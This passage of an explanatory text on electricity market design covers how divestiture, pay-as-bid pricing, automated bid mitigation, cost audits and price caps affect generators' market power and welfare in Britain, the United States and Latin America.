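Suppose the two equal firms each sell a fifth of their capacity to the same new company. The three firms then own 40, 40 and 20 per cent of capacity, the price falls from 57.7 to 55.3, and the loss falls from 60 to 30. About 2.5 of the remaining loss is misallocation, because the smallest firm adds the smallest markup. Splitting both original firms in half would reduce the loss to 12.

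Green (1996), in *Increasing Competition in the British Electricity Spot Market*, compared similar options for England and Wales. He found that the regulator's plan for a partial sale should substantially reduce deadweight loss. Splitting up the dominant firms would reduce it more, but he thought this was politically unrealistic. Encouraging new companies to enter before their capacity was needed would tend to reduce welfare.

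The government could have created more companies at privatisation. It originally gave National Power 60 per cent of conventional capacity so that the company would be large enough to take on the nuclear stations. Its advisers concluded late in the process that the nuclear stations could not be sold at a reasonable price. According to Newbery, the parliamentary timetable then left too little time to divide the generators again.

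In 1996, National Power and PowerGen leased about 6 gigawatts of coal plant to a new rival, Eastern, which had to pay them £6 for every megawatt-hour it generated. Fuel for a coal plant cost about £12 per megawatt-hour, so the payment raised Eastern's marginal cost by about half. The payment was a transfer, but Eastern had to cover it in its bids, which could leave its plants idle while plants that cost more to run were used instead.

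The two companies sold about 10 gigawatts more capacity in 1999 and 2000, which they had agreed to do in return for permission to buy electricity retail businesses. Sweeting found that markups had risen after the first sale instead of falling. Newbery suggests that the companies kept prices high while they looked for buyers.

Margins collapsed once the new owners began competing. Edison Mission Energy bought two coal stations for £1.3 billion in July 1999 and raised their output by more than 30 per cent. It sold them in October 2001 for less than half what it had paid.

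The regulator credited new trading rules, introduced in March 2001, with much of the fall in prices. Newbery objects that prices fell before the rules took effect. In the first version of *Why Did British Electricity Prices Fall after 1998?*, Evans and Green found support for two conflicting explanations. Greater competition and spare capacity might have lowered prices, or the coming change of rules might have ended tacit collusion a few months early.

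In the 2005 version of their paper, Evans and Green favour the first explanation. They simulate prices from April 1997 to March 2004 with a supply-function model and find that the relation between simulated and actual prices did not change. They conclude that lower concentration had a significant effect and the new rules did not. In *Theory and Application of Linear Supply Function Equilibrium in Electricity Markets*, Baldick, Grant and Kahn (2004) also report that their supply-function model of the 1996 and 1999 sales generally matches the data better than earlier analysis. The British record therefore supports divestiture, although the benefits came only after the second round of sales.

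### Paying each bid its own price

The 2001 rules also introduced pay-as-bid pricing, in which the operator pays the seller's asking price for each accepted offer. This applied to the last-minute adjustments that balance supply and demand, which covered about 2 per cent of electricity.

If firms in the three-firm market kept submitting truthful curves, pay-as-bid would cut the buyers' bill from 5,000 to 2,500. But every firm would then sell each unit at cost, so a firm that expected the market to clear at 50 would instead ask for about 50 on every unit that cost it less than that.

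When demand is uncertain, a firm can choose the price of each unit separately. Asking a dollar more earns an extra dollar if the operator accepts the unit, but makes acceptance less likely. If demand doesn't respond to price, Holmberg and Newbery's condition for the best offer becomes

markup = (1 − F) / (f × sum of rivals' Sⱼ′),

where 1 − F is the probability that the operator accepts the unit, and f is the probability density of demand at the level where it only just does so.

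Suppose three equal firms each have a marginal cost of 1.5q, and demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. In the equilibrium that solves the condition, each firm asks 30 + 0.6q for its qth unit. The table compares this with the straight-line equilibrium under a uniform price.

| Demand | Competitive price | Equilibrium under a uniform price | Average price under pay-as-bid |
|---|---|---|---|
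| 10 | 5 | 10 | 31 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 | 35 |
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 40 |
| Average total payment | 1,667 | 3,333 | 1,833 |

Pay-as-bid makes prices higher when demand is low and lower when demand is high. Here it saves buyers a lot of money, but the saving is a transfer from the firms. The three firms produce equal amounts under both formats, so neither format causes a welfare loss.

Most of the high price asked for the first unit would remain without market power. With a very large number of small firms, the first unit would cost almost nothing to make, but its owner would still ask 25, the average competitive price. Price takers would ask, for each unit, the average clearing price they expected in the periods when it ran, and buyers would again pay 1,667 on average.

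Pay-as-bid also lowers average prices in the short run in other models, at least without forward contracts. Genc (2008) cautions that some of these results come from models with short-lived, stepped bids and may not apply to continuous supply functions. Holmberg and Newbery cite an experiment that suggests prices may be higher under pay-as-bid when demand is certain.

Pay-as-bid requires every seller to forecast the clearing price. If the owner of a plant with costs of 30 asks 52 and the market clears at 50, the plant stays idle while plants with costs of up to 50 run. Small firms may find good forecasts too expensive, which could discourage them from entering. The format also has no single price for settling forward contracts. Holmberg and Newbery argue that the extra risk in Britain's balancing market encouraged generators and retailers to merge, which considerably reduced trading in forward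 markets. But they also cite work showing that tacit collusion is less likely under pay-as-bid.

### When firms have to bid at random

The equilibrium in the example exists partly because marginal cost rises steadily with output. Anderson, Holmberg and Philpott (2011), in *Mixed strategies in discriminatory divisible-good auctions*, show that a pay-as-bid equilibrium without random bidding can exist only if the markup times the hazard rate never increases with demand. The hazard rate is f/(1 − F), the density of demand at a given level divided by the probability that demand exceeds that level. In the example, the hazard rate rises and the markup falls in inverse proportion to it, so their product is constant.

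Real markets often do not meet this condition. Plants' marginal costs are roughly constant over a range of output, and imbalances between supply and demand are roughly normally distributed, so the hazard rate rises.

Firms then want to offer their cheap units at the same price as more expensive ones, so their supply curves become flat. Each firm can take most of the market by slightly undercutting the other. But if a firm is pivotal, it will eventually stop undercutting and charge a high price for the demand its rival can't meet. The rival can then raise its price too, and undercutting starts again, so in equilibrium the firms choose their bids at random.

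Random bids can be very wasteful, even when firms have identical costs. In examples with two such firms, Anderson and colleagues find that production costs exceed the minimum by 25 to 100 per cent. The waste is greatest when each firm has almost enough capacity to meet peak demand and offers all of it at one price, because one firm then produces nearly everything. For example, if it costs each firm q² to produce q units, one firm would spend 10,000 to produce 100 units, twice the total cost of two firms producing 50 each.

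### When the lowest bid wins a single contract

A first-price procurement auction applies pay-as-bid to one indivisible contract. The supplier with the lowest bid does all the work and receives the amount it bid. *At What Cost?* (Palazzotto and Cristi, 2026) shows that without a limit on bids, the expected cost in equilibrium can approach the highest possible cost, even if one supplier has the lowest possible cost.

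Suppose one supplier would spend 10 on the work and another 100. In one equilibrium, both choose random bids above 1,000. Each supplier's bids follow a distribution that makes its rival's expected profit the same for every bid above 1,000. The difference in costs is small compared with the bids, so the lower-cost supplier wins only 52 per cent of the time, and the expected cost of doing the work is about 54. As the minimum bid rises, each supplier's chance of winning approaches one half and the expected cost approaches 55. Adding many suppliers with costs of 100 brings the expected cost close to 100.

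The worst ratio of equilibrium cost to minimum cost is R, the highest possible cost divided by the lowest. Rejecting bids above the highest possible cost reduces this worst ratio to 1 + (R − 1)/e². Palazzotto and Cristi prove that this bound is tight.

A lower cap can do better if the buyer can get the work done another way at the highest possible cost. Lowering the cap reduces the waste from the wrong supplier winning, but makes the buyer reject more suppliers who could have done the work for less than the alternative. With the best fixed cap, the worst ratio is roughly √R/e when R is large.

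| Highest cost divided by lowest | Worst ratio, no cap | Worst ratio, cap at highest cost | Worst ratio, best fixed cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 14.4 | 4.1 |

If the buyer knows only the range of costs, then under a mild condition, keeping the cap secret or choosing it at random can improve the worst ratio by at most a constant factor. The worst ratio is always at least √R/8.

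These are worst cases. The two suppliers in the example also have an efficient equilibrium, in which the cheaper one wins with a bid of about 100. The bounds are for a single contract, so they do not apply to electricity auctions, where several firms share the output and submit whole supply curves.

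## Caps and audits on reported costs

Grid operators in the United States let power companies choose their own bids, but may replace a bid that is too far above the plant's estimated cost. New York's operator, NYISO, introduced an automatic version of this rule in 1999, and six US operators now have one, according to *Strategic bid response under automated market power mitigation in electricity markets*. The operator's estimate of a plant's cost is its reference level. In New England's real-time market, the procedure has four steps:

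1. The software checks whether the company is pivotal, using the residual supply index. If it isn't, the procedure stops.
2. It compares the plant's bid with the reference level plus a tolerance of 300 per cent or $100 per megawatt-hour, whichever is lower.
3. If the bid is above that limit, the software works out how much it raised the market price. The procedure continues only if the increase exceeds 200 per cent or $100, whichever is lower.
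4. The software then replaces the plant's whole bid with its reference level.

A plant with a reference level of $40 can therefore bid up to $140. If it bids $141 and also fails the price test, the software cuts its bid to $40, not to $140. The plant still receives the market price, but its bid no longer raises that price. The larger cut is meant to stop companies from going over the limit.

The tolerance is wide enough that the three-firm market would pass every test if its prices were in dollars, even though strategic bidding raises the price from 50 to 108.6. Firm 1's last unit costs 39, so its bid for that unit is 178 per cent above cost. The market price is 117 per cent above the competitive level, and no firm is pivotal.

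If instead no firm could report more than twice its true marginal cost, the limit would bind only on firm 1, the price would fall to 89.4, and the waste would fall from 120 to 28. With a limit of 1.5 times marginal cost, all three firms would bid at the limit. The price would be 75, and there would be no waste because equal percentage markups leave the division of output efficient.

New York is stricter where transmission lines into an area are full. According to NYISO's *Criteria for Imposing Mitigation Measures*, the tolerance in such areas is the lower of the usual one and

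2% × average price over the past year × 8,760 / number of congested hours.

The area around Albany had 187 congested hours in 2018 and an average price of $37.98, which gives a tolerance of $35.58. If companies raised the price by that much in all 187 hours, the year's average price would rise by 2 per cent. The more often an area is congested, the smaller the tolerance. For a plant that the operator must run for reliability, when no other company can meet the need, the tolerance is only 10 per cent or $10, whichever is greater.

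### Whether the threat lowers bids

New England's operator reported that no bids were replaced under the four-step procedure in 2019. Either companies kept their bids down to avoid the penalty, or the limits were too loose to constrain them.

To find out which, the study of New York and New England used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a cutoff. A company whose rivals could supply 99 per cent of demand has almost the same market power as one whose rivals could supply 101 per cent, but only the first has its bids tested. If the test deters high bids, bids should be sharply lower just below 100 per cent than just above it. For New York, the cutoff was the point at which congestion begins. The study used the highest price in each plant's bid, adjusted for gas prices and reference levels.

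Across all companies, the highest bids were about $1 per megawatt-hour lower in both New England and New York when screening was active, but neither difference was statistically significant. An average cut of more than about $2.40 is unlikely in New England, while a cut of up to $5 is possible in New York, where the estimate is less precise.

Some individual bidders did respond: 30 to 40 per cent of those analysed in each market, according to the study's summary, with typical cuts of $4 to $10. The detailed results support that share only for New England, where about a third of 74 bidders changed their bids significantly, with a median cut of $4 to $5. In New York the share was 13 to 23 per cent of 75 bidders and the median cut was $9 to $10, but at least a quarter of these bidders raised their bids. About four bidders in each market would pass the statistical test by chance even if nobody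 responded. The New York results are also weaker because the researchers didn't know where the plants were and used average congestion across the state.

In New England, the companies that responded were larger, with a median capacity of 244 megawatts, compared with 99 megawatts for all the companies analysed. Small companies are rarely pivotal, so they have little reason to respond.

The researchers conclude that the limits are too loose. They simulated New England's 2019 market under tighter ones:

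| Change to the rules | Hours with replaced bids | Average price cut in those hours | Gain to buyers in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | – |
| Price test at $50 or 150% | 5 | $23 | $1.7 million |
| Bid tolerance of $50 or 150% | 15 | $39 | $9.6 million |
| No check for pivotal suppliers | 32 | $65 | $31.4 million |

The simulation holds demand fixed, so buyers' gain, which is the price cut multiplied by demand, is entirely a transfer from generators. Any reduction in deadweight loss would come from cheaper plants replacing more expensive ones, but the simulation cannot show whether this would have happened because it uses bids rather than true costs. It also keeps all the original bids, although companies would probably change theirs under tighter limits.

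### Raising the reference level

A company can also get around the limit by raising its reference level. NYISO prefers to set this level at the lower of the mean and the median of the plant's accepted bids, adjusted for fuel prices, from competitive weekday hours over the past 90 days.

Suppose a plant costs $30 per megawatt-hour to run and the price is usually around $50. The owner can bid $45 and still sell the same amount at the same price in most hours, losing sales only when the price falls between $30 and $45. After 90 days the plant's reference level is $45, and the highest bid the owner can make during a shortage rises from $120 to $145. If the operator replaces that bid, the replacement is $15 above cost.

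NYISO may exclude bids that would move the reference level far from the plant's marginal cost. But to do that it needs another estimate of marginal cost.

In two laboratory experiments cited by the New York and New England study, Shawhan and colleagues (2011) and Kiesling and Wilson (2007), participants playing generating companies successfully manipulated such procedures, for example by inflating their reference levels. The study's own data can't show whether real companies do this, because reference levels are confidential and the researchers had to calculate them from past bids. Any inflated bids would have inflated the calculated levels too.

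Owners can also raise their reference level by reporting a higher fuel price. In New York, they can submit a new fuel price with a bid and don't have to supply an invoice unless the operator asks for one later. If an owner's reports are too high too often, NYISO stops using them for 30 days, then for 60 and 120 days after repeat offences. The rule allows an average overstatement of up to 10 per cent or 50 cents per million British thermal units of fuel, whichever is greater. For a gas plant that burns 7 million units per megawatt-hour, 50 cents per million units adds $3.50 per megawatt-hour.

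Opportunity costs, what a plant gives up later by running now, are harder still to check. Munoz, Wogrin and colleagues (2017), in *Economic Inefficiencies of Cost-based Electricity Market Designs*, describe a 30-megawatt plant that can start only a limited number of times. Starting it costs $1,000 in fuel, and running it costs $70 per megawatt-hour. If a start today rules out a later one when the price would be $200 per megawatt-hour for four hours, the owner loses $24,000 in revenue, or $14,600 after fuel costs. An auditor who counted only fuel would put the cost of starting at $1,000, but accepting the owner's figure would mean relying on the owner's price forecast. California's operator now calculates such costs itself and lets owners include them in their bids.

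Inaccurate reference levels can cause more waste than the market power they are meant to control. Suppose the operator of the three-firm market replaced every bid with a reference level that was accurate for firms 2 and 3 but twice the true marginal cost for firm 1. This is the same as the earlier example in which only firm 1 misreports. The price would fall from 108.6 to 66⅔, so buyers would gain a lot, but waste would rise from 120 to 278.

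### Penalties for false reports

The threat of investigation also limits false reports. In 2021 the federal energy regulator, FERC, settled an investigation into whether Alliance NYGT had submitted offers to NYISO that misstated the fuel its generators used. The company paid a $420,000 penalty and gave up $463,974. In a more recent case, a company agreed to a $51,000 penalty and $78,354 in repayments, plus interest, for breaking New England's offer rules, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Approves Generator Fines for Violations of ISO-NE Offer Rules*.

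If Alliance's repayment equalled its gain, it paid about 1.9 times that gain in total. A penalty of that size makes cheating unprofitable only if the chance of being caught exceeds about 52 per cent. In the New England case, the threshold is about 61 per cent. These thresholds leave out legal costs and damage to a company's reputation. Some penalties are much larger, such as the $410 million JP Morgan paid in 2013 over bids that exploited California's payments for generators' costs.

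In the 2025 fiscal year, FERC staff reviewed more than 2.7 million transactions and used 35 statistical indicators to look for market power in 59 regions or trading hubs. Some disputes about costs involve no accusation of cheating. In March 2025, for example, FERC approved a $528,000 settlement between California's grid operator and EDF Trading over the recovery of fuel costs, as Goodman (2025) reports in *CAISO, EDF Trading Settle Fuel Cost Recovery Dispute*.

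### Markets that run on audited costs

In Chile, Bolivia, Peru, Brazil and Central America, the operator or regulator audits each plant's fuel costs and technical limits instead of having generators submit supply curves. The operator then meets demand at the lowest audited cost. Plants must be available to run, so a company can't easily withhold output.

Accurate and complete audits remove markups and the waste they cause. In the three-firm market, the price would be 50 and the waste zero. The case for auditing was strong when these countries opened their markets, because they had few companies, weak transmission networks, and large hydroelectric reservoirs whose owners could profit by holding back water at peak times. Munoz and colleagues cite a study by Arellano that found that Endesa, the largest hydropower owner in Chile at the time, would have had strong incentives to do this if it could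 bid.

When audits are rare, a company can still overstate its fuel costs, understate its capacity, or claim that a plant has broken down, which a regulator can hardly verify.

Even an honest audit can give the wrong figure, because audited costs usually leave out opportunity costs. Munoz and colleagues describe a market with 100 megawatts each of hydropower, coal and gas, which generate at $5, $30 and $50 per megawatt-hour. The gas plant has to pay for a fixed amount of gas whether or not it burns the gas. The true cost of using any leftover gas is its resale value. If the owner can't resell it and would pay a penalty for not taking it, the true cost is negative.

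Chile's operator tries to correct for this by setting the cost of surplus gas to zero when the owner asks. The table shows the hourly waste under each method when demand is 150 megawatts.

| What the owner can do with surplus gas | True cost per MWh | Waste with an audited cost of $50 | Waste with a cost of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resell it for $27 | $27 | $150 | $1,100 |
| Pay a $20 penalty | −$20 | $3,750 | $0 |

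If the audited cost is $50, the gas plant stays idle while the coal plant runs. If it is zero, the gas plant runs ahead of the hydro plant, which is right only in the second case. An owner without market power would choose the right figure in both cases if it could bid.

Audits also don't stop companies from raising prices by building too little. When plants have spare capacity, the price equals the audited cost of the last plant running. It rises above that only when capacity runs out, so companies with few rivals gain by making shortages more frequent. Munoz and colleagues compare three versions of a market with two companies:

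| | Audited costs | Strategic bids | Efficient plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of each company (MW) | 504 | 603 | 904 |
| Peak price per MWh | $124 | $99 | $24 |
| Off-peak price per MWh | $56 | $75 | $12 |
| Welfare per year | $1.21 billion | $1.23 billion | $1.38 billion |

In one model, companies build more capacity when they can bid strategically than when their costs are audited, because each megawatt earns them more outside the peak. Welfare is slightly higher as a result, but this ranking depends on the numbers chosen and reverses if off-peak demand is about a seventh lower. In other models, companies in audited markets build too many peaking plants, because the price is high whenever a peaking plant sets it.

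Munoz and colleagues prefer the US approach of replacing bids only when a company is likely to have market power. Bids in other hours can reflect opportunity costs that an auditor would miss. They accept that audited costs may still suit small systems, where a good monitoring department could be too expensive.

### One price cap for the whole market

A regulator can set a market-wide cap without knowing each plant's costs. The cap can also lower bids that are well below it. In the earlier example with three equal firms and no production costs, the price is the cap times the square of the share of capacity in use. Lowering the cap from 1,000 to 500 therefore cuts the price from 250 to 125 when half of capacity is in use.

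A lower price cap reduces firms' best markups at every level of output. The firms' last units sell at the cap, so lowering it makes their supply curves rise less on the way to full capacity. Each firm then offers more extra output for every dollar the price goes up, which reduces its rivals' best markups by the markup formula. Holmberg and Newbery find this effect whenever the cap is low enough to bind on the highest offers.

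In the equal-firms market, a cap can also reduce deadweight loss. With two firms, if a cap held the price at 52, buyers would take 48 units and the loss would fall from 60 to 4. But if the regulator set the cap at 42.3, which is 7.7 below the competitive price, the firms would make only 42.3 units, because each additional unit would cost more than the cap to make. The loss would then be 60 again, even if those units went to the buyers who valued them most.

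Real caps are usually far above most plants' running costs, so the main danger is that they limit prices in hours of shortage, when peaking plants recover their fixed costs. The peaking plant described earlier needed ten hours of shortage a year at £2,500 per megawatt-hour. With a cap of £500, it would need 54 hours.

An operator can make up the difference with the capacity payments described earlier. Since these don't depend on energy bids, Holmberg and Newbery expect combining them with a low cap to reduce both markups and excessive entry. PJM, for example, buys capacity in a separate auction with its own price cap. FERC (2025) describes that cap as the higher of a new plant's estimated cost and 1.75 times its estimated net cost.

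Lowering the cap during a long shortage would make the shortage worse if neighbouring markets were bidding for the same power. To reassure investors that the cap won't be lowered then, Holmberg and Newbery suggest making electricity regulators more independent, as governments have done with central banks.
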